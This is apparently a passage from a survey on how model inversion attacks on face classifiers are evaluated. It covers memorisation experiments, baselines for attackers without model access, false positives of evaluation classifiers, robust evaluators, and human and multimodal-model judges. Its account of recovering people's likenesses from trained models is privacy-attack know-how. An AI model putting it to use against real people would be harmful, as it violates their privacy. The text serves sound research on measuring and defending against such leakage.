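For a class-level claim, an attack doesn't need to produce as many images as the private set contains, because one good face per person is enough. PPA keeps 50 images per person, while FaceScrub has about 200 per person. The evaluator should fix the number of images kept per person in advance, then report both the share of all kept images that succeed and the share of people for whom the image ranked highest by the attacker succeeds.

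### Attack accuracy and memorisation

Most papers report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the target class. Two experiments by Torp and colleagues are evidence against treating high attack accuracy as a sign that the model has memorised its training images.

In the first, Torp and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the FaceScrub photographs, so that a label no longer stood for one person. A network can learn such labels only by memorising each image's label. ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, memorised the labels of 99.6% of its training images and classified 0.1% of new images correctly. They then attacked it with PPA and measured the distance, in FaceNet's features, from each reconstruction to the nearest training image of the attacked class. The distance was 1.249, against 0.768 for the same network trained with the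 correct labels. The smaller ResNet-18 gave almost the same result (1.251 against 0.781). They did not use attack accuracy because it is not well defined when a label no longer stands for one person.

A model can therefore memorise the label of every training image and still resist PPA. This does not make the photographs safe, because an attack designed to extract individual images might have done better. PPA searches for a face that scores highly for a label, and when labels are permuted, the images under one label have no face in common. Its generator also probably could not have produced the private photographs. The network had to memorise only which label went with each image, which takes far less information than the image itself.

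In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted most of every image before training. To choose which pixels to keep, they first trained a network with an adjustable weight on each pixel position and a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. They then discarded that network, blanked the zero-weight positions in every training image, and trained a new network on what was left. For ResNet-152, 2.2% of the 50,176 positions remained, or about 1,100 pixels. Less accurate models usually leak less, so the fairest comparison is with an ordinary model that they stopped training early, at about the same accuracy.

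| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, PPA | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

Deleting the pixels gave little protection beyond what the lower accuracy alone would have given. With PPA, reconstructions from the deleted-pixel model were even slightly closer to the private images by FaceNet distance than those from the early-stopped model (0.819 against 0.852). The protection was somewhat larger for ResNet-18, where attack accuracy was lower than for the early-stopped model by 7 points with PPA and 10 points with IF-GMI.

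A face can be recognisable in a picture of 33 by 33 pixels, which has about as many pixels as survived here (roughly 1,100), although the surviving pixels may be spread less evenly. The generator has learned from public photographs what faces look like, so it can fill in the rest. Torp and colleagues suspect that this strong prior knowledge explains the result. The attack cannot have extracted the deleted values from the model, because the model never received them.

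The experiment also exposes a gap in some mathematical guarantees, which limit how precisely an unbiased estimator could recover the training data. An estimator is unbiased if its guesses average out to the true value, whatever that value is. No unbiased estimator of the deleted pixels exists, so the guarantee for those pixels is as strong as it can be. But requiring unbiased guesses rules out the use of prior knowledge, which a face generator provides.

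*SoK* seems to point the other way, since it concludes that models which memorise more are more vulnerable. It scores memorisation of an image x_i with label y_i as

mem(i) = P[f(x_i) = y_i, trained with x_i] − P[f(x_i) = y_i, trained without x_i]

where f is the trained model. The average score fell from 1.000 for a model trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to 0.301 for one trained on 20,000, and GPT-4o most often preferred the reconstructions from the smallest set. However, the smallest set has just one photograph per person. Without that photograph the model cannot learn the person's label at all, so the score is 1 almost by construction. With only one photograph, class-level and sample-level leakage are also nearly the same thing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of having fewer photographs per person.

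The trend is not steady either. For the KEDMI attack, GPT-4o chose the model trained on 2,000 photographs for 157 targets and the one trained on 5,000 for 227, although the second model had memorised less. The two papers also test different claims. Wen and colleagues asked which reconstruction looked most like a chosen photograph, while Torp and colleagues asked whether a reconstruction showed the right person. Torp and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the kind of features a model relies on, which they link to its robustness against adversarial examples.

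High attack accuracy is evidence of class-level leakage, provided that the evaluation classifier is reliable. A claim about memorised photographs needs a further comparison, which takes little extra work. Before training, the evaluator randomly splits each person's photographs in half and trains the target model on one half. After the attack, the evaluator measures the distance from the reconstructions to each half. Equal distances suggest that the attack recovered only the person's likeness. If the reconstructions are consistently closer to the training half, the model has also leaked something about those particular photographs.

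### What the attacker could have guessed without the model

An attack can produce a realistic image without learning anything from the target model. When Balle and colleagues attacked handwritten-digit classifiers trained with strong differential privacy, they still got realistic digits, but the digits were badly wrong. A face generator will similarly return a convincing face for any label, so every success rate should be compared with that of an attacker who has the same prior knowledge but no access to the model.

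Jayaraman and Evans show how much the baseline can matter by comparing attribute inference with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of predicting a missing value from the known ones. On census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. The best existing type of attack, which had access to the model, was right 83% of the time, so nearly all of its apparent success was possible without the model.

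The results changed when the attacker had fewer records from the same population to learn from. In another test, on Texas hospital records, each method picked the 100 patients it ranked most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of those picks that were correct, by the number of records available to the attacker.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
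| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 auxiliary records, the white-box attack beat imputation by 2 points, which is within the reported variation between runs. With 50 records, it beat imputation by 26 points. The same model therefore appears to add almost no risk when the attacker is well informed, but considerable risk when the attacker is poorly informed. The evaluator should report results for several choices of auxiliary data, because a single choice can hide this difference.

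Balle and colleagues turn the baseline into a formula. Let Z be the secret image, drawn from the attacker's prior beliefs, ℓ the measure of error, and η the largest error that still counts as success. The best an attacker can do without looking at the model is to output the single guess z_0 with the highest chance of success:

κ(η) = sup over z_0 of P[ ℓ(Z, z_0) ≤ η ]

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, consider an attacker who has narrowed the secret down to n equally likely candidates, so a guess made without the model is right with probability κ = 1/n. Balle and colleagues proved that against a model trained with ε-differential privacy, no attack succeeds with probability above κ · e^ε, even if the attacker knows every other training image. With ε = 3 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 0.001 × 20.1, or about 2%. With the same training,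 but an attacker who has narrowed the list to ten, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees no protection.

To apply the same idea to face reconstruction, the evaluator can submit one fixed face for every target and count the successes. If success is measured by attack accuracy, that face can succeed for only one person, because the evaluation classifier gives it a single label. If the rule instead accepts any face within a certain distance, one bland face might match 30 people out of 1,000. An attack with a 4% success rate would then be only slightly better than this 3% baseline.

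For distances, Balle and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour oracle, which returns whichever of the attacker's existing images is closest to the secret image. This is a demanding baseline, since a real attacker could not tell which image was closest. On the object photographs of CIFAR-10, the oracle's average squared error was 0.0291. Their attack, which knew every training image except one, reached 0.0049, so it must have learned something from the model. When the attacker did not know the random starting values of the model's parameters, the error rose to 0.0931 and the attack no longer beat the oracle. Hayes and colleagues add a second reference line, the average distance between random images, to show the error expected from a useless reconstruction.

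For model inversion with a generator, three controls show where the success comes from.

The first control is the generator alone. The evaluator draws as many images as the attack would output, without using the target model, and scores them in the same way for every target. Under attack accuracy, each image gets exactly one label, so the control's average success rate over C classes is known in advance to be 1/C, which is 0.19% for FaceScrub's 530 people. For distances and for human or multimodal judges, the evaluator has to measure the control's score. KEDMI and PLG-MI use the target model to train their generators, so for these attacks the control needs a new generator trained without the target model.

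The second control is the same attack on a model that never saw the target person. The evaluator trains another copy of the model, with a stranger's photographs in place of the target's under the same label, then runs the attack on that label and scores the output against the original target. Any remaining success cannot have come from the target's training photographs. It may come from a lenient measure, a chance resemblance between the target and the stranger, or photographs of the target in the auxiliary data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but the evaluator can replace many people in one retrained model.

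The third control is to change the auxiliary data. Wen and colleagues replaced each auxiliary set with a similar but distinct one, for example FFHQ in place of CelebA faces, and the generator-based attacks became moderately worse. They conclude that these attacks do more than fill in plausible images from the auxiliary data. The result supports that, but also shows that part of the measured success depended on how closely the auxiliary images resembled the private ones. For Inv-Alignment, a change of auxiliary data improved FID from 358 to 330, which suggests that this attack made little use of the better-matched images.

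A planted marker gives more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues trained a model on CelebA images, some of which had a 16-by-16-pixel black square in the bottom-right corner. DeepInversion and Revealer both reproduced the square. DeepInversion uses no auxiliary images, so its square can only have come from the model. Inv-Alignment never reproduced the square, even with marked images in its auxiliary data. However, a marker that the model has learned strongly is easy to reproduce, so reproducing it does not prove that an attack can recover the ordinary details of a single photograph.

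Even an attack without a generator can depend on prior knowledge. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines attacks that search for images satisfying equations that link a trained network's parameters to its training data. The attacker's only prior knowledge was the range of valid pixel values, which determined where the search began. As that knowledge became vaguer, the reconstructions became much worse and eventually failed entirely. Shifting all the training data by a secret amount also protected the data, even against an attacker who knew the original range. Without any knowledge of what the data looked like, the equations did not necessarily reveal the training set.

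## Testing class membership with a second classifier

To support the claim that an attacker knows what someone looks like, an evaluator has to decide whether each reconstructed image shows the right person, often for thousands of images. In early papers, researchers mostly judged the reconstructions by eye. Zhang and colleagues introduced numerical measures along with their GMI attack, including attack accuracy, which uses a second classifier.

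### The standard procedure

The evaluator takes four steps.

1. Train an evaluation classifier, E, on the private data. It has the same list of classes as the target model but a different architecture.
2. Check E on photographs of the same people that were not in its training set.
3. Attack a fixed number of classes and keep a fixed number of images for each.
4. Give each kept image to E, and count how often the target class gets the highest score (top-1 accuracy) or one of the five highest (top-5 accuracy).

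For N images x_i with target classes y_i,

Acc@k = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ y_i is among the k highest-scoring classes of E(x_i) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. "Attack accuracy" without a number usually means top-1. On FaceScrub, random guessing would give 0.94% for top-5, against 0.19% for top-1. When Chen and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network trained on CelebA with KEDMI, keeping five images per person, they measured 72% and 92%. Top-5 accuracy is more forgiving, so it stops separating strong attacks sooner.

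The check in step two matters because E stands in for a human observer. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used an Inception-v3 network, the common choice for high-resolution attacks, and reported held-out accuracies of 96.9% on FaceScrub and 91.2% on CelebA. But held-out accuracy does not measure how often E gives the attacked person's name to a face that looks nothing like them. Every held-out photograph shows somebody on the list, and E has no output for "none of these people", so it gives a stranger's face one of the 530 names.

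Researchers have not always followed the rule about architecture either. In the usual CelebA experiments, E is a network from the face.evoLVe project, pretrained on a large set of celebrity photographs and fine-tuned on the private data. One of the three standard target models comes from the same project.

### Why the target model's own score is no test

A high score from the target model shows only that the search worked, as PPA's three misleading faces illustrate. Struppek and colleagues note that restricting the search to realistic images does not prevent misleading images.

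In an example with handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues trained the target model on the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker's generator on 5 to 9. When they attacked the class "0" with GMI, the generator tended to produce a 6, the closest shape in its training data. The target model accepted these images as "0" because its training data had no 6s and it had no label for them. The evaluation classifier, trained on all ten digits, rejected them. Over all the attacked digits, GMI's attack accuracy was 8%, against 68% for KEDMI.

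A second classifier worked well here because it had more classes than the target model. In face recognition, the second classifier, E, normally has exactly the same classes as the target model. If an attack produces an image of a stranger who shares a few distinctive features with the target person, neither model has a label for that stranger.

### Type I adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a classifier err. In the familiar kind, called Type II, a change too small for people to notice makes the classifier switch to another label. A Type I example has the opposite defect: the image no longer resembles the class at all, but the classifier keeps the label. If f is the classifier and f_oracle an idealised human judgement, an altered version x′ of an image x is

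- a Type II example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f_oracle(x′) = f_oracle(x);
- a Type I example if f(x′) = f(x) and f_oracle(x′) ≠ f_oracle(x).

Ho and colleagues point out that false positives in model inversion fit the Type I definition exactly, with the target model as f, a private photograph as x, and the reconstruction as x′. Model inversion attacks also resemble one method of making Type I examples, since both repeatedly adjust an input until a fixed classifier gives it a high score.

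Any reconstruction that the target model accepts and people reject fits the definition of an adversarial example, whatever the cause, so the match in definitions proves little by itself. Adversarial examples can make attack accuracy misleading because they transfer. An example built to fool one classifier often fools others with different architectures, as long as they learned a similar task from similar data. The evaluation classifier learned the same task from the same photographs. If some faint texture is enough to tell one person from the other 529, both networks may rely on it.

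### The transfer experiment

Ho and colleagues tested this by using PPA to attack a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub and keeping only the reconstructions that did not show the target person. Inception-v3 still assigned 89.04% of these failures to the target class. For comparison, they drew the same number of real faces at random from FFHQ, which has no people in common with FaceScrub, and gave each one a random FaceScrub name as its target. Inception-v3 assigned 0.94% of these faces to their target class.

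Changing the architecture of the evaluation classifier helped only a little. MaxViT, which has a very different design, passed 73.95% of the failed reconstructions and 0.22% of the real faces. For PLG-MI on CelebA, the rates were 97.55% and 0%. In 18 other setups, 41% to 94% of the failed reconstructions passed.

The comparison with real faces is less informative than the huge difference suggests. With random names, any classifier will agree at about the chance rate of 0.19%. The reported 0.94% is five times higher and happens to equal the chance rate for top-5 accuracy. The experiment shows that failed reconstructions contain information that leads a second classifier to the target, but not whether people could also see it. A face with the right sex, age and hair but the wrong nose and jaw would fail a test of identity, yet it could still be closer to the target than to anyone else on the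 list.

Chen and colleagues' results give some evidence of such partial likeness. They used another classifier to check whether reconstructions had the same attributes as the private images. GMI's reconstructions matched the sex 86% of the time, although its attack accuracy on their three CelebA models was between 21% and 32%. Many of the failed reconstructions must therefore have had the right sex, though guessing would also be right fairly often.

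A better control would use real photographs of strangers that the target model also assigns to the target class. Nobody has optimised those photographs, so if failed reconstructions passed E much more often than the photographs did, the optimisation would be the likely cause. Without that control, it is reasonable to accept Ho and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial features explain many false positives, but not to estimate what share they explain. The cause makes little difference to attack accuracy, because E counts the wrong person as a success either way.

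### Rescoring 27 attacks

Ho and colleagues then measured how often this happens in standard experiments. They collected reconstructions from 27 setups. Twenty-three used one of five attacks (PPA, IF-GMI, PLG-MI, LOMMA or KEDMI) against undefended models trained on FaceScrub, CelebA or Stanford Dogs, and four used PPA against defended versions of ResNet-101. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model, to classify whether each reconstruction showed the same person or breed as four real photographs.

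They treat the judge's answers as the truth and describe the evaluation classifier by two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the judge's successes that E also accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the judge's failures that E accepts. If s is the share of all images that the judge accepts, attack accuracy is

A = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR

For PPA against ResNet18 on FaceScrub, s is 28.37%, the TPR is 94.58% and the FPR is 90.09%. Out of 10,000 reconstructions, that gives:

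| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E accepts | 2,683 | 6,453 | 9,136 |
| E rejects | 154 | 710 | 864 |
| Total | 2,837 | 7,163 | 10,000 |

Attack accuracy is therefore about 91%, but the judge accepts only 2,683 of the 9,136 images that E counts as successes, or 29.4%. This is close to the judge's acceptance rate for all images, 28.4%. For images that E rejects, the rate is 17.8%. Because E accepts nearly all images, its acceptance gives almost no information about whether the judge will accept an image.

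TPR minus FPR measures how well E's verdicts match the judge's. It is 100 points when the two always agree, zero when their verdicts are unrelated, and 4.5 points here. If both rates stayed fixed, an attack that never produced the right person would have an attack accuracy of 90%, and one that always did would reach only 95%.

The table gives eight of the setups. The last two columns follow from the others.

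| Attack, target model and private data | Accepted by judge | Attack accuracy | TPR | FPR | Gap (points) | Counted successes confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18, FaceScrub | 28.4% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% | 4.5 | 29% |
| PPA, MobileNet-V2, FaceScrub | 47.2% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 6.3 | 49% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18, FaceScrub | 34.5% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 3.6 | 35% |
| IF-GMI, the same, generator trained on artworks | 1.6% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 72.2% | 18.7 | 2% |
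| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | 73.7% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% | −1.0 | 74% |
| LOMMA, VGG16, CelebA | 79.9% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.7% | −0.7 | 80% |
| KEDMI, VGG16, CelebA, generator trained on FFHQ | 38.1% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 41.3% | 3.0 | 40% |
| PPA, ResNeSt-101, Stanford Dogs | 74.6% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 61.1% | 28.0 | 81% |

In 21 of the 22 undefended face setups, the gap is between −2.2 and 8.3 points. The exception is the attack whose generator was trained on 1,336 artistic portraits. The judge accepted very few of its images, possibly in part because a painted face is hard to match with a photograph, even one of the same person.

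PLG-MI on CelebA has the highest false-positive rate, 99%, a figure that Ho and colleagues feature prominently. It means that the judge accepted 99% of the failed images, but it is easy to misread as the share of accepted images that were failures. The judge accepted most of PLG-MI's images, and 74% of these counted successes are confirmed, so attack accuracy is too high by 25 points. PPA against ResNet18 has a lower false-positive rate, but its attack accuracy is too high by 63 points. The last column shows how many of the reported successes are real, which is usually what someone reading a paper wants to know.

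The negative gap for PLG-MI does not show that E is more likely to accept wrong faces than correct ones, because E rejected too few images to separate good ones from bad ones in either direction. The published percentages fit a total of 1,500 images, which would mean E rejected only 19, and the judge had accepted 17 of those.

E's output is most clearly informative on Stanford Dogs, where E accepted 89% of the judge's successes but also 61% of its failures. The gap between these two rates was 18 points in an additional test on CIFAR-100, which covers everyday objects and animals, and under 3 points for a label-only attack on CelebA faces, according to Ho and colleagues. Perhaps breeds and objects differ more visibly than people do, so a reconstruction that a classifier accepts is more likely to look right too, but two datasets are too few to be sure.

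Attack accuracy can look nearly correct even when E misjudges many individual images. For KEDMI with the FFHQ generator, the judge accepted 38% of the images and E accepted 42%, but E missed 56% of the images the judge accepted and accepted a similar number that the judge rejected. Ho and colleagues attribute such misses to a shift in style, because E was trained on CelebA crops and the reconstructions look like FFHQ photographs. For PLG-MI, E missed 1.5% of the judge's successes with a CelebA generator and 11% with an FFHQ one.

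All of these rates depend on the judge, which also makes mistakes. Measured against human judgement, the false-positive rate was 43.7% for the evaluation classifier, E, and 15.1% for the judge. Measured against the judge's answers, E's median false-positive rate across the 23 undefended setups is 78%, so the judge may make E look worse than people would, although the mix of images may also differ. Random mistakes by the judge would also push the TPR and FPR closer together. The main result for ResNet18 doesn't depend on which images E rejected, because E rejected fewer than 9% of them. If the judge's 28.4% is about right, at most 31% of the counted successes could be real, even if every rejection was correct.

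### Comparisons between attacks and models

In the data from Ho and colleagues, the inflated score often fails to identify the stronger attack or the more private model, because some results are inflated more than others.

Of the six FaceScrub models attacked with PPA, ResNet18 has the highest attack accuracy, but the judge accepted fewer images from it than from four of the others. MobileNet-V2 ranks fourth in attack accuracy but has the highest acceptance rate, at 47%, while none of the other five exceeds 31%. On CelebA with VGG16, PLG-MI's attack accuracy is nearly nine points higher than LOMMA's, but its acceptance rate is six points lower. Repeating the judge's evaluation three times changed acceptance rates by about a point or less in nearly every setup, so random variation in the judge's answers does not explain these reversals.

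The architecture of E seems to have a modest effect. For the CelebA models, E was FaceNet112, which belongs to the same family as one of the target models, FaceNet64. With LOMMA and KEDMI, each run with two generators, the false-positive rate was highest for FaceNet64 in three of the four comparisons, by one to four points. Most of the false positives remain when the target model has an unrelated design, so the private data and list of classes that it shares with E apparently matter more.

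A defence can also change how well false positives transfer. Some defences freeze the early layers of the target model or alter its training labels, which makes the model's features less similar to E's. This alone can lower attack accuracy, even if the faces remain just as recognisable. In the four defended setups, the gap between the two rates was wider, at 12 to 17 points, but E missed between 44% and 69% of the judge's successes.

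Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, found a similar mismatch between attack accuracy and human judgment. Their attack, Diff-MI, replaces the usual generator with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They fine-tune this model so that the target model gives its images the intended labels. Against VGG16 on CelebA, fine-tuning raised attack accuracy from 76% to 93%. Raters saw three private photographs of a person beside two reconstructions, one made with fine-tuning and one without, and chose the more similar reconstruction. They picked the fine-tuned one 47% of the time, which is close to chance, so the gain in attack accuracy brought no visible gain in likeness.

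The same raters preferred Diff-MI to PLG-MI in 73% of pairs, although PLG-MI's attack accuracy was four points higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters tend to choose the more realistic image when asked about similarity. This could account for part of both results, since fine-tuning made the images less realistic and PLG-MI's images were less realistic than Diff-MI's. Even so, attack accuracy did not match the human judgements it was meant to stand in for.

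### Scoring the same images with a robust classifier

If E makes the same mistakes as the target model because the two learned in the same way, one remedy is to train E differently. Smith and colleagues did this with adversarial training. At each step, the developer slightly changes every training image in the way that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed copies. The model then has to use coarser patterns, which people are more likely to see, instead of faint ones that a small change would erase.

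Their robust evaluator is another Inception-v3, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.031 at each pixel. Its held-out accuracy is 93.3% on FaceScrub and 83.4% on CelebA, somewhat lower than the standard version's. They ran PPA against 13 versions of ResNet-152 and gave the same saved images to both evaluators. The table shows four of these versions, including one protected by BiDO, a defence that weakens the link between a model's inputs and its internal features. The table also gives the FaceNet distance from the private images.

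| Target model | FaceScrub: standard E | FaceScrub: robust E | FaceScrub: FaceNet distance | CelebA: standard E | CelebA: robust E | CelebA: FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 | 0.459 | 0.518 | 0.852 |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.494 | 0.832 | 0.362 | 0.387 | 0.923 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 | 0.415 | 0.713 | 0.822 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.887 |

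On FaceScrub, switching from the standard evaluator to the robust one, with the same target models, attack and images, lowered measured attack accuracy from 0.823 to 0.463 for the undefended model and raised it from 0.430 to 0.901 for the strongly adversarially trained model. Adversarial training therefore appears to cut leakage roughly in half under the standard evaluator but roughly double it under the robust one. The same reversal occurred with IF-GMI, where accuracy fell from 0.976 to 0.754 for the undefended model and rose from 0.677 to 0.975 for the strongly trained one.

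The fall for the undefended model on FaceScrub fits the account of false positives in the previous experiments. The robust evaluator's held-out accuracy is only 3.6 points lower, which cannot explain a drop of 36 points. The standard evaluator was probably responding to faint patterns that the attack had copied from the target model. On CelebA, however, the robust evaluator gave the undefended model a slightly higher score than the standard one did, despite being less accurate on real photographs. DenseNet-169, a second architecture, shows the same pattern, with a fall on FaceScrub (0.890 to 0.641) and a rise on CelebA (0.503 to 0.681), so robust evaluation is not simply a stricter version of the usual test.

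The rise for the adversarially trained models is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues argue that these models rely on visible facial structure, which the attack recovers but a standard evaluator misses. As evidence, they plot which pixels the attack targets as it runs. For the adversarially trained models, these pixels trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face more clearly than for any other model.

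But the objection to the standard evaluator also applies here. The robust evaluator was trained on the same photographs, with the same list of people and by the same method, as these target models. On FaceScrub, the evaluator and the strongly trained target also had the same limit on pixel changes, 0.031. Two such models could easily share features, and an image that one assigns to a person would then tend to get the same label from the other, whether or not it looks like that person. The scores also rose on CelebA, where the two target models were trained against much smaller changes (0.0025 and 0.01), so the effect doesn't require identical settings.

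Distances measured with FaceNet partly support each evaluator. Reconstructions from the weakly trained model are closest to the private images, which agrees with the robust evaluator. Those from the strongly trained model are slightly further away than those from the undefended model, which agrees with the standard evaluator. On FaceScrub, reconstructions from the BiDO model and the strongly trained model are about equally far from the private images (0.832 and 0.849), yet the robust evaluator accepts 49% of the first set and 90% of the second. Some of that difference is probably due to features that the robust evaluator shares with the strongly trained model. The FaceNet distances cannot settle the question, though, because FaceNet may miss the same facial structure as the standard evaluator.

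Smith and colleagues also tried to predict each model's leakage from its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under adversarial attack. For models not used to fit the formula, the predictions explained more of the variation in the robust evaluator's scores than in the standard evaluator's, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.701 against 0.598. This is weak evidence that the robust evaluator's scores are the right ones, because the better fit could come from either a real link between robustness and leakage or a bias in the evaluator towards images from robust models.

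Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. They use the disagreement between the two as a minimum estimate of how much the result depends on the choice of evaluator, which is the safest reading. The two scores differ by less than 3 points for BiDO on CelebA, but by 47 points for the strongly trained FaceScrub model. When the difference is that large, people or a multimodal judge need to look at the images, and the study did not include this step.

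### When attack accuracy can be corrected

If an evaluator knows E's two error rates, the equation for attack accuracy can be solved for the true share of successes:

s = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction works tolerably well for Stanford Dogs. An attack accuracy of 81.98% gives a success rate of (81.98 − 61.07) / (89.11 − 61.07), or 74.6%, and an error of one point in attack accuracy would change that estimate by 3.6 points. For PPA against ResNet18, the denominator is only 4.49 points, so the same error changes the estimate by 22 points. Small errors in the estimated rates have a similar effect. When the denominator is that small, no correction can recover the success rate from attack accuracy.

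Rates from another paper can't be reused either. Across the 27 setups, the false-positive rate ranges from 15% to 99%, depending on the attack, the generator, the target model and any defence. To apply the correction, an evaluator has to label a sample of images from each new setup, but the success rate can be estimated directly from those labels, without the correction. With 400 randomly chosen reconstructions, each of a different person, an estimate near 28% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, not counting the judge's mistakes. That estimate is far more accurate than an attack accuracy of 91% computed from every image.

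Attack accuracy is still worth reporting because it is easy to compute and most earlier results are available only as attack accuracy. It is more useful if researchers also report E's architecture, training method and held-out accuracy, the score from a second classifier trained differently, and the share of a random sample of counted successes that people or a multimodal judge confirmed.

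## Judging likeness with people and multimodal models

People can judge likeness directly, without learning the target model's classes from its training data. Their answers still depend on the photographs they see and the question they answer. These choices vary so much between studies that "human evaluation" in two papers may refer to tests with little in common.

### Line-ups

Fredrikson and colleagues tested their 2015 attack with a line-up. They reconstructed a face for each of the 40 people in their dataset and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one reconstruction beside five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not present, which was true in 20% of the tasks. The correct photograph was held out of training, so a right answer showed that the reconstruction resembled the person,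 not that it reproduced a training image. In a tenth of the tasks, the researchers replaced the reconstruction with a real photograph to measure how well workers could match faces. Workers earned 8 cents per task, plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and the researchers ran each batch three times.

For the simplest of the three networks, workers answered 75% of the tasks correctly, and they identified the person up to 87% of the time when the person was present. Random guessing among the six answers would be right 17% of the time. The lower overall figure suggests that workers did worse when the person was absent. "Skilled" workers reached nearly 95%, but they had been selected for completing at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy, which raises the group's measured accuracy. For example, if every worker had a true accuracy of 75% and did five tasks, those with at least four right answers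 would average 87.5%.

The difficulty of a line-up also depends on the other faces. Suppose a reconstruction shows only a general type that fits one person in ten, such as a bearded man with dark hair. A worker who picks at random among the faces that fit will find the target in (1 − 0.9⁵) / (5 × 0.1), or 82%, of line-ups with four randomly chosen distractors. A vague likeness can therefore produce a high identification rate. If a fifth random distractor replaces the target, the same worker will wrongly pick somebody in 41% of line-ups, so an evaluator should report results with and without the target separately.

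*DiffMI* (2025) presents an attack on face recognition models (a different method from the similarly named Diff-MI). Ten participants judged whether a reconstruction showed the same person as the target, and also picked the target from a pool of candidates. Several participants remarked that two of the male candidates looked too similar. Look-alikes make the test harder, but they are useful for testing a claim about identity because participants can't find the right face by sex and hair colour alone.

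### Preference tests

Most later studies ask raters to compare reconstructions with each other. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), raters preferred the new attack, LOKT, to an older label-only attack 64% of the time. In *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), raters preferred a new black-box attack to an earlier one 74% of the time. Other studies use the same kind of test for defences. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024) compares BiDO with a defence based on transfer learning. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) compares three defences, including negative label smoothing, which alters the training labels. On FaceScrub, raters picked the reconstruction from the model trained with negative label smoothing as the least similar about 48% of the time, where chance would give 33%.

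| Study | What raters saw | What they chose | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* | Five photographs, two reconstructions | The better match | 50 people, 10 raters each |
| *Prediction Exposes Your Face* | Five photographs, two reconstructions | The better match | 50 people, 20 raters |
| *Model Inversion Robustness* | One photograph, two reconstructions | The better match | 300 people, 10 raters each |
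| *Be Careful What You Smooth For* | Five photographs, three reconstructions | The least similar | 150 people from each of two datasets |
| Qiu and colleagues (MIBench) | Five photographs, reconstructions from different attacks | The three most similar | 60 people, 160 raters |

A single reference photograph encourages raters to favor images with the same pose and lighting, much as a pixel score does. With several photographs, they can see which features stay the same.

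None of these tests gives a success rate. If both reconstructions show strangers, the rater still has to choose one, so an attack could win 74% of comparisons without ever reconstructing the right person. The results also depend on which attacks are compared. Adding or removing one would change the shares in the MIBench study, where raters put PPA's image among the three most similar 56% of the time, IF-GMI's 42% and PLG-MI's 33%.

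Raters may also be responding to realism, as Li and colleagues acknowledged of their Diff-MI study. They asked about realism separately, and the four alternatives to Diff-MI came out in the same order as they did for similarity. Raters found Diff-MI's images more realistic than PLG-MI's in 86% of pairs, but more realistic than those made without fine-tuning in only 33%. Li and colleagues conclude that image quality matters more once attack accuracy is high enough. That may be true of what people prefer, but a test of likeness fails if raters can choose a realistic image of a stranger over a distorted image of the right person.

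### Asking people for a yes or no

Measuring how often an attack succeeds requires raters to judge each reconstruction on its own. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) did this on Mechanical Turk in *Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation*, an early draft of the 27-setup study. Workers saw one reconstruction (Image A) beside four photographs of the target (Set B) and had up to 60 seconds to answer "Does Image A depict the same individual as the images in Set B?" Each FaceScrub setup had 4,240 questions, eight for each person, and each CelebA setup had 1,500, five for each of 300 people.

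Workers accepted between 54% and 79% of the reconstructions from undefended models. In one setup, Ho and colleagues also tried an adversarially trained evaluation classifier and an ensemble of three classifiers, which still accepted 63% and 72%, respectively, of the images that workers had rejected. The draft therefore recommended human judgement as the primary test of model inversion, but the version published in 2026 proposes a multimodal judge instead.

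### How the multimodal judge works

The judge is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The evaluator puts each reconstruction in its own picture, with four private photographs of the class and the same question that workers answered. In a fixed accompanying prompt, Ho and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert in face recognition and ask it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles, glasses and other accessories, and to answer only yes or no. The attack's success rate is the share of "yes" answers.

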